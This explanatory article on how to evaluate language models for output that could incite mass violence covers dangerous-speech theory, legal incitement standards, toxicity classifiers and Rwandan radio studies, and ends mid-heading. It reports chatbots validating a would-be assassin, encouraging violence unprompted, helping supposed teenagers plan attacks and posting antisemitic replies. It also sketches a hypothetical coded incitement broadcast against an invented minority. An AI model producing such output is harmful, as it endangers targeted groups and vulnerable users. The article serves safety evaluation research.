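# Evaluating language models for output that could incite mass violence

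## What does it mean for a model's output to incite mass violence?

Incitement is speech that urges others to commit a crime or violence, and many countries punish it even if nobody acts on it. Mass violence is large-scale physical violence against people because of the group they belong to, as in genocide, massacres and pogroms. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text, can write the kind of speeches, leaflets and posts that have often come before such violence. An evaluation for incitement tests how readily a model writes such material and how dangerous that material would be.

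Suppose two people ask a model for a short radio announcement about the Velmari, an invented minority in an invented country. Both want it to warn listeners, in a calm official tone, that the Velmari have been storing weapons and will attack before the harvest, and to ask every household to be ready. One is a history teacher who wants a class of sixteen-year-olds to analyze the text and see how such broadcasts work. The other is a militia spokesman who will read it on air that evening in a valley where his group and the Velmari fought last year. The model gives both of them the same hundred words, but the militia's broadcast may help to get people killed.

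This is why evaluators ask whether an output *could function as* incitement, which depends on its possible effect on people as well as on what it says. *Dangerous Speech: A Practical Guide*, from the Dangerous Speech Project founded by the legal scholar Susan Benesch, takes the same approach. It defines dangerous speech, Benesch's term, as any expression, in words or images, that can increase the risk that its audience will commit or condone violence against another group. The guide uses "increase the risk" instead of "cause" because people commit violence for many reasons and nobody can reliably isolate the effect of a speech, so calling a text dangerous is an educated guess about its likely effect. The definition includes "condone" because in most outbreaks a few people do the killing and many more tolerate it.

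Taken literally, "could" covers almost everything, since even an accurate news report of a bombing by a Velmari gunman could inflame someone. The guide narrows this by always requiring both inflammatory content and an audience susceptible to it. The speaker, the medium and the wider context then raise or lower the danger. Testers therefore have to specify the audience. The teacher's handout contains inflammatory content but has no susceptible audience, though it could reach one if a pupil posted a photo of it in a group chat.

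### Three routes from model to audience

The militia spokesman takes the most familiar route, requesting a text and then publishing it. The model writes the text, and the person chooses when to broadcast it, on which station and to whom. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) note in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, that researchers have already documented extremists using AI to write propaganda and to translate and localise their messages. Much of what the model adds is volume. A speaker quoted by Good Morning America (2025) made this point about antisemitic material, saying that bots can now produce and spread it without relying on people to write it.

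A chatbot's audience can also be a single user. Under the Dangerous Speech Project's guide, a lone attacker can be an "audience" of one. Dukić and colleagues give the example of the man behind the 2021 Windsor attack, who had a long relationship with an AI companion on the app Replika and came to see the assassination of Queen Elizabeth II as a moral act. The chatbot validated what he told it, though it never explicitly advocated terrorism. Because the big chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, a model that tends to agree that some minority is a menace can do so with a great many people, each in a separate, private conversation.

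The remaining route is for the model itself to post in public. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users' questions on the social network X, where anyone can read the replies. In July 2025 it gave antisemitic answers there, a few weeks after Musk had said he wanted it "retrained" because he found it too politically correct. X later posted that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts. Users had prompted the replies, but no person read them before they went out. The replies were antisemitic, but that alone does not show whether they made violence more likely.

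Each route to incitement needs a different kind of test. When the model is a ghostwriter, a tester can score single texts. When it is a private chatbot, the tester needs to assess the whole conversation. When it runs a public account, the tester needs to look at what it posts under pressure from real users' replies. A good result on one test is weak evidence of how the model will do on the others.

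### Neighbouring harms

Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, whether or not it makes violence more likely. The Dangerous Speech Project describes hate speech and dangerous speech as overlapping only in part, because much hate speech inspires no violence in those who hear it, and dangerous speech often works through fear and need not be hateful. An insult shouted at a Velmari woman on a bus hurts her directly, while the radio announcement does harm through what it persuades other people to do, even if no Velmari ever hears it. Some dangerous speech doesn't mention the target group and instead denounces members of the speaker's own group as traitors, so a filter looking for attacks on the Velmari would miss it.

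Dangerous speech is also broader than incitement. The Velmari announcement asks households to be ready but doesn't urge anyone to attack. Whether a court would call that incitement depends on criteria such as the six-part Rabat test, from a UN-sponsored plan of 2012. No country's penal code makes dangerous speech itself a crime, and the Dangerous Speech Project does not want one to. An evaluation of what a text could do is closer to Benesch's concept of dangerous speech than to the crime of incitement.

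Working definitions for raters tend to blur this line. Under the template in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026), a text counts if it calls for, encourages or praises a harmful action against a protected class, meaning a group defined by a trait such as religion or ethnicity. This includes a call to burn down a minority's places of worship, but not a statement of anger at the minority's members. The harmful actions include deportation and the loss of civil rights such as voting, so the template covers more than mass violence. But although it names Benesch's framework as its primary theory, the template could miss a calm warning that the Velmari are about to attack, because such a warning need not call for, encourage or praise anything.

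Helping to plan an attack is a different harm from incitement. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 AI systems with hundreds of prompts imitating people who organise terrorist activity, and that 60% of the systems failed. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) also keeps a tracker of more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. These figures concern help for people who have already decided to attack, not persuasion. A model that refuses to list bomb components might still write a radio announcement that incites violence.

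Urging violence and helping to plan it overlap when a text assembles the attackers, as when a broadcast tells them which street to gather on and when. Both can also appear in the same test. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes an investigation by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate and CNN in which eight of ten chatbots helped supposed teenagers plan violence. One of the ten, Character.AI, encouraged violence in seven cases, urging action against public figures without being asked. This is urging, but speech against an individual usually falls outside dangerous speech unless the person stands for a group.

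Radicalization is a slower process, which Dukić and colleagues define as people adopting extremist ideologies or conspiracy theories, increasingly building their identity around them and, in some cases, coming to support violence. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), Mackenzie Rice of the Christchurch Call Foundation said that much existing safety work had concentrated on operational misuse. The foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, uses its own test, Elevate, to examine how chatbots affect a person's motivation while it is still forming.

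The results of Dukić and colleagues show the overlap with incitement. Their analysts posed as users of ten chatbots, raised antisemitic, misogynist and anti-migrant themes, and coded about 1,800 responses by hand. They report that no model suggested or encouraged violence. Yet they rated 216 responses as higher-risk, 162 of them from Arya, the chatbot of the fringe platform Gab. Of the 216, they labelled 32 as framing a threat as existential and urgent, and 29 as encouraging preparation for warfare or vigilante groups. That last figure seems inconsistent with the report that no model encouraged violence, unless "encouraging violence" means doing so explicitly. For an incitement test, the existential-threat responses are the main concern. They may contribute to a lonely user's slow radicalization, and if read out in the valley they would have the same effect as the radio announcement.

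### How a test works

A tester gives the model a *prompt*, the text it responds to, and collects the output, which may be a *refusal*. Refusals vary a good deal between products. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) put versions of the same request to four consumer chatbots. Claude refused every version, Gemini supplied harmful content, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it could start, and ChatGPT fell in between. Counting refusals doesn't measure whether a model's output could incite violence, because turning the history teacher away prevents no violence, and a model that complies with the militia's request may still produce text too bland to move anyone.

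A *benchmark* is a fixed set of prompts or scenarios with rules for scoring, so that different models face the same test. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice build one by writing scenarios that resemble messages from a vulnerable user, having a simulated user carry on each conversation with the chatbot, and scoring the conversation against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Human raters can do the scoring, and so can a *judge model*, a language model that scores another model's outputs against the same criteria. Judge models are cheap and fast. Windeler and Rice check theirs against experts, whose verdicts they treat as the standard.

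Experts disagree too. On the Elevate benchmark, a model fails a conversation when most judges fail it, because, as Rice explained, people differ over where to set the threshold of risk.

Any such test makes two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a harmless text that the test marks as dangerous, and a *false negative* is a dangerous text that it lets through. Two ratios summarise them:

- precision = dangerous texts flagged ÷ all texts flagged
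- recall = dangerous texts flagged ÷ all dangerous texts

Suppose a model produces 1,000 texts, of which 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 80 texts, of which 40 are dangerous. Precision is 40/80, or 50%, and recall is 40/50, or 80%. There are 40 false positives and 10 false negatives. A test that flagged all 1,000 texts would have perfect recall but only 5% precision, so neither measure is very informative alone. Researchers often combine them in the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is about 0.62 in this example. "Macro F1" is the average of the F1 scores for each category, such as dangerous and harmless.

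### Why a toxicity score is a poor substitute

Automatic toxicity classifiers were not built to detect incitement to mass violence, though running a model's outputs through them would save a great deal of work. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi) quotes an influential definition of toxic speech as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a ...". The militia's listeners will want to hear more, so a classifier based on this definition could miss the incitement.

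The best evidence comes from research on *fear speech*, language that aims to make its audience afraid of a group, often as a threat to the audience's existence. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) describes it as often sounding reasoned or cautionary, whereas hate speech tends to be openly derogatory. In *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate*, Saha, Garimella and colleagues (2021) collected messages from more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups discussing Indian politics and labelled some 27,000 of them, about 8,000 as fear speech against Muslims. On these messages, a list of hateful words specific to India reached a macro F1 of 0.53 and a leading hate speech model reached 0.49. Random guessing on this mix would score a little under 0.5. The Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier that scores text from 0 to 1, scored fear speech 0.48 on average and hate speech 0.57.

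A later study added the comparison that matters most, with ordinary posts. Saha, Garimella and colleagues (2023), in *On the rise of fear speech in online social media*, had about 10,000 posts from the social network Gab labelled by hand and ran them through the same classifier:

| Type of post on Gab | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.69 |
| Fear speech | 0.51 |
| Normal | 0.47 |

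The claim in the study's abstract that fear speech has "almost zero toxic content" is an overstatement, since fear speech scored 0.51. But normal posts score nearly as high, so a threshold low enough to catch typical fear speech would also flag many ordinary posts, and raising it to avoid that would miss most fear speech. The scores may be close partly because the researchers picked posts by keyword, so even the "normal" ones probably touched on heated subjects. Still, the pattern does not depend on one classifier. *Fear and Loathing on the Frontline* (2024) used a different one, Detoxify, on labelled Gab posts and found average scores of 0.46 for fear speech and 0.65 for hate speech. Detoxify's usual cut-off for "toxic" is 0.5, so the average fear speech post would not be flagged.

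In one post that the 2023 study presents as typical of fear speech, the writer says a column of migrants is heading for the border, calls it a threat to national security, and asks what the army is for if it cannot stop an invasion. The post contains no insults. One of the study's examples of hate speech is a string of obscenities telling another user to get off the poster's timeline, which is abusive but doesn't urge anyone to act against others. Fear speech also seems to spread more widely. The heaviest posters of fear speech had more followers than the heaviest posters of hate speech, and a slightly larger share of those followers (21% against 18%) never posted either kind. Neither study by Saha and colleagues measured whether fear speech led to violence, but the findings do show that a toxicity score can barely distinguish a frightening argument from an ordinary post.

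Training a classifier on fear speech itself helps only somewhat. The one that Saha and colleagues built for Gab reached a macro F1 of 0.63. Its human labellers also had trouble agreeing, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Berezin and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than the training data. A text-only detector scores only the words, *f(x)*, but harm is a property of an event made up of the words, the context and the audience, *(x, C, a)*. They say this is why detectors flag dialect and reclaimed slurs but miss coded abuse. It also fits the Velmari case well, where the words stay the same while the context and audience change. However, they propose measuring how far an audience perceives a breach of its norms and how much stress that causes. This measure would be a poor fit for incitement, because the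 listeners who might take up weapons are likely to be the ones who find nothing wrong with the announcement.

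## What must speech do before the law calls it incitement?

Whether the militia spokesman commits a crime by reading out the Velmari announcement depends on which law applies. The international offence of inciting genocide requires the most extreme message, a call to genocide, but no proof that the speech was likely to lead to it. Human rights law also covers calls to lesser harms, and under the Rabat test a court should treat them as crimes only if harm is reasonably probable. American law protects even open advocacy of violence unless the speaker intends the violence and it is both likely and imminent.

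### Direct and public incitement to commit genocide

The offence of inciting genocide grew out of the trial of Julius Streicher, who published the antisemitic weekly *Der Stürmer*. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted him in 1946 of crimes against humanity for inciting the murder of Europe's Jews, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's article *Incitement to Genocide in International Law*. Two years later, Article III(c) of the Genocide Convention made "direct and public incitement to commit genocide" a crime in its own right. Genocide means killing, or certain other acts, with the intent to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group.

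UN tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia later interpreted the terms. Their main appeal rulings appear in *Direct and public incitement to commit genocide*, a digest from the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT), which took over the two courts' remaining work.

"Direct" means that the speech must appeal to its audience to commit genocide, not just suggest it vaguely or indirectly. The appeal can be in code. Judges ask what the intended listeners understood at that time and place, even if outsiders would find the words ambiguous. The Rwandan politician Eliézer Niyitegeka urged attackers at a public meeting of about 5,000 people to "work", a synonym for killing Tutsi, and the tribunal convicted him. A speech that remains ambiguous even in context cannot support a conviction.

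The "public" element of incitement excludes private conversations, meetings and messages. According to the rulings in IRMCT's *Public incitement*, Callixte Kalimanzira's exchanges with men guarding roadblocks did not count as public because the message reached only those men and not the general public. There is no minimum audience size, but the audience must be unselected. In another case, prosecutors argued that a closed meeting of officials should count because officials have the means to start massacres. The judges accepted that this might be true but found that it did not make the meeting public, so the element doesn't depend on how dangerous the speech is.

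The speaker must intend to incite others to genocide, which presupposes that the speaker wants the group destroyed. A broadcaster who stirs up hatred only to win listeners doesn't commit this offence, even if massacres follow.

Speech can be incitement to genocide even if no killing follows. Lawyers call such a crime *inchoate*, meaning that it is complete before the harm it aims at occurs. Incitement is complete as soon as the speaker utters or publishes the words. When the United States proposed in 1948 to drop incitement from the Genocide Convention, delegates rejected this by 27 votes to 16. Many of them explained that the Convention could prevent genocide only if it punished incitement that had not yet led to genocide. Callixte Nzabonimana, a later defendant, argued that prosecutors should at least have to prove that a speech was likely to cause genocide, but the appeal judges disagreed.

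In *instigation*, by contrast, the speaker is liable for crimes that other people went on to commit, and prosecutors have to prove that the speech contributed substantially to those crimes.

### The Rwandan and Yugoslav cases

Jean-Paul Akayesu, mayor of the Rwandan commune of Taba, was convicted on 2 September 1998 in what the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Paul Akayesu* describes as the first judgment for genocide by an international court. One count was incitement, for urging a crowd of more than 100 people to eliminate "the enemy". The trial judges held that incitement could be implicit and still direct, depending on the listeners' culture and language. They also recalled that a Polish delegate at the drafting of the Genocide Convention had thought it enough to cast suspicion on a group and blame it for economic troubles. That standard would cover much ordinary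 political abuse, and it is hard to reconcile with the requirement that incitement be more than a vague suggestion.

The tribunal drew the line more firmly in the "Media" case. In 2003 it convicted Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, founders of the radio station RTLM, and Hassan Ngeze, editor of the newspaper *Kangura*. The appeal judges overturned much of this four years later. Their reasons are set out in ICTR's *Summary of Judgement, Nahimana et al. v. The Prosecutor* (2007), from the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda:

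- Hate speech that doesn't directly call for genocide falls outside the offence, however vicious it is.
- None of the RTLM broadcasts that the judges examined from 1 January to 6 April 1994 was direct incitement to genocide. Some of those after 6 April, when the genocide began, were. The trial judges should have identified more clearly which broadcasts they meant.
- Nahimana was not guilty through his own acts, because nothing showed that he played an active part in the later broadcasts. He remained guilty as a superior who knew, or had reason to know, what his staff were broadcasting and failed to prevent or punish it.
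- Barayagwiza was not guilty of incitement, since prosecutors had not proved that he controlled the station's staff after 6 April.
- Some *Kangura* articles from 1994 did incite genocide, although prosecutors had not proved that the newspaper contributed significantly to the killing.

The *Kangura* finding is the clearest example of an inchoate offence, because Ngeze's incitement conviction stood without proof that anyone had acted on the articles. All three men received shorter sentences, with Nahimana's reduced from life to 30 years. Justice Initiative's *The Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al* credits the appeal with clarifying a distinction between hate speech and international crimes that the trial judges had blurred. The organisation had intervened to argue about that distinction, so it isn't neutral, but the judgment supports its account.

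The Yugoslavia tribunal was less willing to treat hateful speech as a crime in the case of the Bosnian Croat politician Dario Kordić. Prosecutors charged him with persecution, a crime against humanity, partly for encouraging and promoting hatred. In ICTY's *Definition and Elements of the Crimes*, a chapter of the trial judgment, the judges held that this conduct was not persecution by itself, because it was less grave than the other crimes against humanity and was not a crime under customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. The judges added in their notes that international case law offered "scant support" for prosecuting speech short of incitement.

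The courts in Kordić and the Rwandan cases were mostly ruling on different crimes, and both refused to treat hatred alone as incitement to genocide. Some accounts nonetheless treat Kordić as contradicting the Rwandan rulings.

Proving what a speech caused is much harder than proving what it called for. In 2018 appeal judges convicted the Serbian politician Vojislav Šešelj over a single speech in the village of Hrtkovci, in which he told Serbs to get rid of their Croat neighbours. MICT's *Appeal Judgement Summary for Vojislav Šešelj* (2018) explains that Croats left under threats and harassment soon afterwards, and that the perpetrators' actions closely matched his words. The judges found that other statements he made, including repeated threats of "rivers of blood", were capable of emboldening perpetrators. They did not convict him for those statements because some of the crimes came too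 long afterwards and the evidence of any effect was circumstantial.

Scholars have pointed out that courts apply the offence of incitement to genocide more narrowly than they describe it. The American legal scholar Gregory Gordon wrote in 2008 that no international court had ever prosecuted incitement unless genocide or another large-scale atrocity had followed. Richard Ashby Wilson, another scholar of these trials, noted that the Akayesu judges seemed to reintroduce causation by asking for proof of a possible causal link between the speech and the murders. The precedents therefore contain no confirmed examples of incitement that was not followed by an atrocity, which are the examples a preventive test would most need.

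A recent UN inquiry fits Gordon's pattern. In September 2025, the commission of inquiry on the Occupied Palestinian Territory concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza and that President Isaac Herzog, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant had incited it. The commission is not a court, so its finding is not a conviction. Israel's foreign ministry rejected the report as distorted and false. In 2024, after the International Court of Justice quoted him, Herzog had complained that critics twisted his words by using fragments. His complaint bears on whether the speech was "direct", since judges have to read a statement in its context.

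### Article 20(2) and the Rabat test

Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, covers more than incitement to genocide. It requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, but they need not make it a crime. The Kordić judges noted that early drafts would have required a criminal offence, while the final wording requires only a prohibition by law.

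In 2011 the UN human rights office, OHCHR, held expert workshops on four continents to find out how countries were applying the article. It found trouble in both directions. OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), which the experts adopted in Morocco, complains that states fail to prosecute real incitement while using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. The plan separates speech that deserves criminal punishment from speech that may justify a civil suit or administrative penalty, and both from speech that is merely troubling and should carry no legal sanction. For criminal cases it proposes a test with six parts:

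1. Context: the social and political situation when the speaker made and spread the statement.
2. Speaker: the person's or organisation's standing with the audience.
3. Intent: negligence and recklessness are not enough, and neither is merely circulating material.
4. Content and form: how provocative and direct the speech is, its style, and the kind of arguments it uses.
5. Extent: how public the speech is, by what means and how often it spreads, how many people it reaches, and whether they have the means to act on it.
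6. Likelihood, including imminence: a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting action against the target group, with a fairly direct causal link.

According to a later summary, *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"*, the plan suggests that a statement must meet all six parts to be a criminal offence. On this reading, a speech with a powerful speaker, a huge audience and a vicious message would not be criminal if the speaker lacked intent.

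The test in the Rabat Plan gives judges a good list of questions, but some are clearer than others. A court can find that intent or a reasonable probability of harm is present or absent. But the plan lists context and speaker as matters to consider, and leaves judges to decide how tense a country or how influential a person has to be. The parts also overlap, since the plan treats context as evidence of both intent and causation.

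The Rabat test and the genocide offence both treat incitement as inchoate, meaning the speech can be a crime even if nobody commits the act it calls for. But the Rabat test requires a court to identify some risk of harm, while the Nzabonimana ruling does not require this for incitement to genocide.

### The American rule in Brandenburg v. Ohio

In American law, incitement is a narrow exception to the First Amendment's protection of speech. In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, told a filmed rally that if the government went on suppressing white people, there might have to be some revenge. Ohio convicted him under a law against advocating violence for political ends, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Under the rule it set, which still applies, a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only when the speaker aims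 to produce *imminent* lawless action and the speech is *likely* to produce it.

The US Supreme Court applied the imminence requirement strictly in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). As police cleared a street during an antiwar protest, Gregory Hess said the crowd would take the street later, or again. The Court read this as, at worst, advocacy of illegal action at some indefinite future time, and overturned his conviction. The Kordić judges surveyed national laws and placed the United States at one end of the spectrum and Germany at the other. Germany punishes incitement to hatred and some degrading insults against parts of the population.

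The Brandenburg test does not depend on who the victims are. Urging a crowd to smash a shop window immediately can count as incitement, while calling for a people to be destroyed next year may not.

### One broadcast under the three standards

The original Velmari announcement warns of an attack and asks households to be ready. Suppose the militia spokesman adds a line asking listeners to finish a job they began last year once the harvest is in. He uses a farming term that everyone in the valley understands to mean killing Velmari families. The harvest is six weeks away. In every version below, the speaker wants the Velmari destroyed.

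| Version | Incitement to genocide | Rabat test | Brandenburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning alone, on local radio | Probably not, unless listeners hear "be ready" as an order to kill | Arguable, because the content is indirect | Not met |
| The warning with the coded line, on local radio | Met | Probably met | Probably not met, because the harvest is weeks away |
| The coded line on a public web page, from an unknown man with no following | Possibly met | Not met: speaker, extent and likelihood all fail | Not met |
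| The coded line with "tonight" in place of the harvest, shouted to an armed crowd beside the Velmari quarter | Met | Met | Met |

The obscure web page is the least dangerous version, yet it could still be incitement to genocide, because that offence doesn't depend on whether anyone is likely to act. The radio warning alone may be far more dangerous, but it would probably not meet the definition of that offence because it contains no call to kill. American law, under Brandenburg, requires the violence to be imminent, so it mostly doesn't cover a broadcast that prepares listeners over six weeks. Neither of the two international standards has the same requirement.

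An evaluation that used legal guilt to measure danger would therefore miss some dangerous speech and flag some speech that isn't dangerous. Of the three standards, the Rabat test is closest to what an evaluator needs, because it considers both the content of a speech and the circumstances that make it dangerous.

### What carries over to a model's output

A tester usually has a text and little else. The table sorts the elements by the evidence that would settle them.

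| Evidence needed | Incitement to genocide | Rabat test | Brandenburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | An explicit appeal to commit genocide; the group it targets | Content and form | Whether it urges a lawless act, and for when |
| Facts outside the text | How listeners understand a coded appeal; whether the audience is public | Context, speaker, extent, likelihood | Likelihood; whether circumstances make the act imminent |
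| The speaker's mind | Intent to incite, and to destroy the group | Intent to promote hatred publicly | Intent to bring about imminent lawless action |

A rater can judge only one of the six Rabat parts from the text alone. Four more depend on facts that a tester could supply as a *stated context*, an account of the speaker, audience, setting and medium given to the rater along with the text. The remaining part, intent, is difficult because no court has a settled way of finding it in a model, whether or not models can have intentions. If testers kept the rule that all six parts must be met and looked for intent in the model, every output could pass as harmless.

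The Media case offers a partial solution. The trial judges had used "intent" to mean the purpose of a speech as shown by its language and other evidence, apart from what its author had in mind. IRMCT records that the appeal judges accepted that purpose in this sense helps to decide whether a speech is incitement. The trial judges had also named "critical distance" as the key factor in assessing a publication's purpose. A rater could look for critical distance in a model's output by checking whether the text presents the threat from the Velmari as fact or quotes the claim in order to examine it. The history teacher's handout might show that distance if it came with questions and commentary, but the bare announcement would not.

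The other option is to stipulate the intent. The tester tells the rater to assume that a militia spokesman who wants the Velmari dead will read the text aloud, and the rater judges how well it would serve him. This rating measures how useful the output would be to an inciter, not whether the model or anyone else has incited anything.

### Whose intent?

When a model has written the words, there are four possible answers to whose intent should count, and each works best for a different way the words can get from the model to an audience.

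One answer is to treat the model's output as the user's speech. If a militia spokesman requests an announcement from a model and broadcasts it, he is the obvious defendant, since none of the legal elements requires an inciter to have written the words. The offence of inciting genocide is complete when he utters or publishes them, so the model's draft is not yet the crime. This approach handles ghostwriting well, but it fails when a user asks an innocent question and the model's reply contains incitement the user didn't request.

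The intent could be that of the deployer, the company or person who puts a model into service, for example by running it as a public account. Nahimana's conviction as a superior is an imperfect parallel. He was liable for broadcasts he had not made, and a company that knows its account is calling for attacks on the Velmari and leaves it running seems to be in a similar position. But his liability rested on authority over human staff who committed the crime themselves, and a model is not a subordinate in that sense. A merely careless company would not meet Article 20's intent requirement either, because recklessness is not enough.

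The developer who trained the model is usually further from the broadcast. Someone who built a model to spread calls for genocide could have the necessary intent. A developer who released a general-purpose model with weak safeguards would normally lack it, even if the failure was foreseeable. In the Kordić judgment, the judges called expanding the mental element of a crime "an easy but dangerous approach", because it can turn criminal liability into guilt by association. Their warning concerned members of political organisations, but it applies equally to a company's engineers.

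Civil law can reach developers and deployers without proof that they wanted violence. The Rabat plan itself recommends considering damages and administrative penalties and keeping criminal sanctions as a last resort. Two American rulings of May 2025 came near the question, although neither concerned incitement:

- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI over her son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. If courts settled on that view, Brandenburg might not protect such output at all.
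- In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. OpenAI denied liability, pointing to its warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A Georgia state court ruled for the company, partly because Walters had not shown that it was at fault.

The Florida ruling allows for treating a chatbot as a product whose maker owes users a duty of care. The Georgia ruling shows how hard it can be to win a claim that requires proving the company was at fault.

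Sometimes no human intends the result. A model may answer an ordinary question about a land dispute with a call to drive out the Velmari, and post it before any employee has read it. The post could meet every outward element of incitement even though no person meant to incite anyone. In a private chat, the offence of inciting genocide would also fail because the conversation is not public. A chatbot could therefore give the same call to a million people in separate private chats without anyone committing that offence.

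## Does speech make mass violence more likely?

A court can convict someone of inciting genocide even if no killing follows. The effect matters more for an evaluation, because scoring texts for danger is of little use unless such texts make violence more likely. Studies of Rwanda, the United States and Germany suggest that they can. In Rwanda and Germany, the effects seem to have been strongest among people already inclined to violence.

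It is hard to tell whether hateful media causes violence, because the two would appear in the same places even if neither caused the other. Extremists who run a radio station put their transmitters where they have supporters, and people who already hate a minority seek out material against it. Researchers therefore look for differences in exposure that arise by accident, such as when a hill blocks a radio signal or a server failure takes a website offline.

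### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

RTLM, the radio station whose founders the Rwanda tribunal prosecuted, called Tutsi people cockroaches and presented killing them as self-defence. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how much violence the station caused by comparing villages that could receive it with nearby villages that could not. Because Rwanda is hilly, two villages at the same distance from a transmitter can have very different reception, depending on whether a hilltop blocks the signal.

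He used engineering software to predict the signal in every 90-metre square of the country, then calculated what share of each of 1,065 villages had reception. To measure violence, he counted the people whom local courts later prosecuted for taking part in the genocide in each village. In simplified form, his main equation is:

log(people prosecuted) = β × (share of the village with reception) + controls

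The controls include distance from the transmitter, the village's altitude and ruggedness, and a separate baseline for each commune (the district a village belongs to). The remaining differences in reception come mostly from the hills between a village and the transmitter, which should be unrelated to how much people there hated Tutsi. If RTLM made no difference, β should be close to zero.

Yanagizawa-Drott found a β of about 0.5. Because the equation uses logarithms, a village with full reception had around 65% more participants than a similar village with none. Few villages had full reception, so it is more realistic to consider a one-standard-deviation increase in reception, a typical difference between villages, which raised participation by 12–13%. He found no effect when he ran the same test on Radio Rwanda, the state station, whose broadcasts were much less extreme. This suggests that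 what RTLM broadcast mattered, not just access to a radio.

Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM accounted for about 51,000 participants, or 9.9% of the total. Its share was larger for violence by militias and other organised groups, at 29%, or about 22,000 people. He attributes about 6,000 of these to direct exposure and the other 16,000 to spillovers, meaning that militia violence in a village rose when people in neighbouring villages, up to 10 kilometres away, could hear the station. Killers interviewed after the genocide described militia reinforcements arriving from the surrounding hills to lead larger attacks, which would produce this pattern. He found no spillovers among civilians who killed outside organised groups.

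These figures are for participants, not deaths. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that the station may have caused about 50,000 deaths, but only by assuming that deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, which he calls speculative. The estimate also does not account for the possibility that, without RTLM, the organisers would have found another way to reach people.

Danning (2018), who worked for an American free-speech group, the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, criticizes Yanagizawa-Drott's measure of exposure in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* Danning argues that radio reception is a poor guide to who was listening. Farmers in Zambia and Kenya carried portable radios to their fields, and Rwandans may have done the same on hillsides where the signal was better than at home. One Rwandan militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop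 listening to RTLM, then told people what he had heard. Danning also found that adding reception to Yanagizawa-Drott's model did not improve its predictions of participation in villages that were not used to fit it.

The failed prediction is a good reason to treat 10% as a rough figure. The objection about listening is weaker, because if the broadcasts also reached people in villages without a signal, comparing villages would tend to understate the broadcasts' effect. Danning considers the result somewhat of an outlier, since earlier studies tended to play down RTLM's role, but concedes that 10% is a relatively modest estimate and at least partly consistent with those studies.

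### Does Straus's account conflict with this?

The political scientist Scott Straus reached a conclusion about the same station that sounds quite different. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he argues against the popular image of a "radio machete" that turned listeners into killers. He surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators, chosen at random in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered the question said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the most important reason. Most said that someone had recruited them face to face, usually an official, another influential person or a group of violent men.

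Straus also points out that most of the killing took place in April, while the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May or later. This is a real problem for the view that the broadcasts drove the genocide. But the record is limited, because only four of the 34 broadcasts for which he had transcripts definitely came from the peak weeks, and 11 had no date. His argument that the station's range did not match the places where violence began is weaker still, because he did not know the range and had to use four hypothetical versions of it.

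Straus allows that radio had some effect. Perpetrators who said radio had incited them were more likely to have led attacks and committed more violence, although they may already have been the most extreme people. In and around the capital, attackers targeted people and places that RTLM had just named. In a later version of the argument, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), Straus concludes that radio "emboldened hard-liners and reinforced face-to-face mobilization".

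The two accounts are mostly compatible. A militia leader might hear RTLM and then recruit a man in the next village who has no radio. The recruit would truthfully tell Straus that a person brought him in, and Yanagizawa-Drott would count him as a spillover. Even by Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, 90% of participation had other causes.

The village comparison also cannot refute Straus's main claim that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider setting of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) made this point about an early draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper. Every village he compared was in a country with a civil war and a government that wanted Tutsi dead, so his method shows what radio added under those conditions but not what the same broadcasts would have done in peacetime.

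They differ over how much radio mattered. Straus calls its effects "marginal", which is a fair description of 10% of all participation but not of 29% of militia violence.

### The Birth of a Nation

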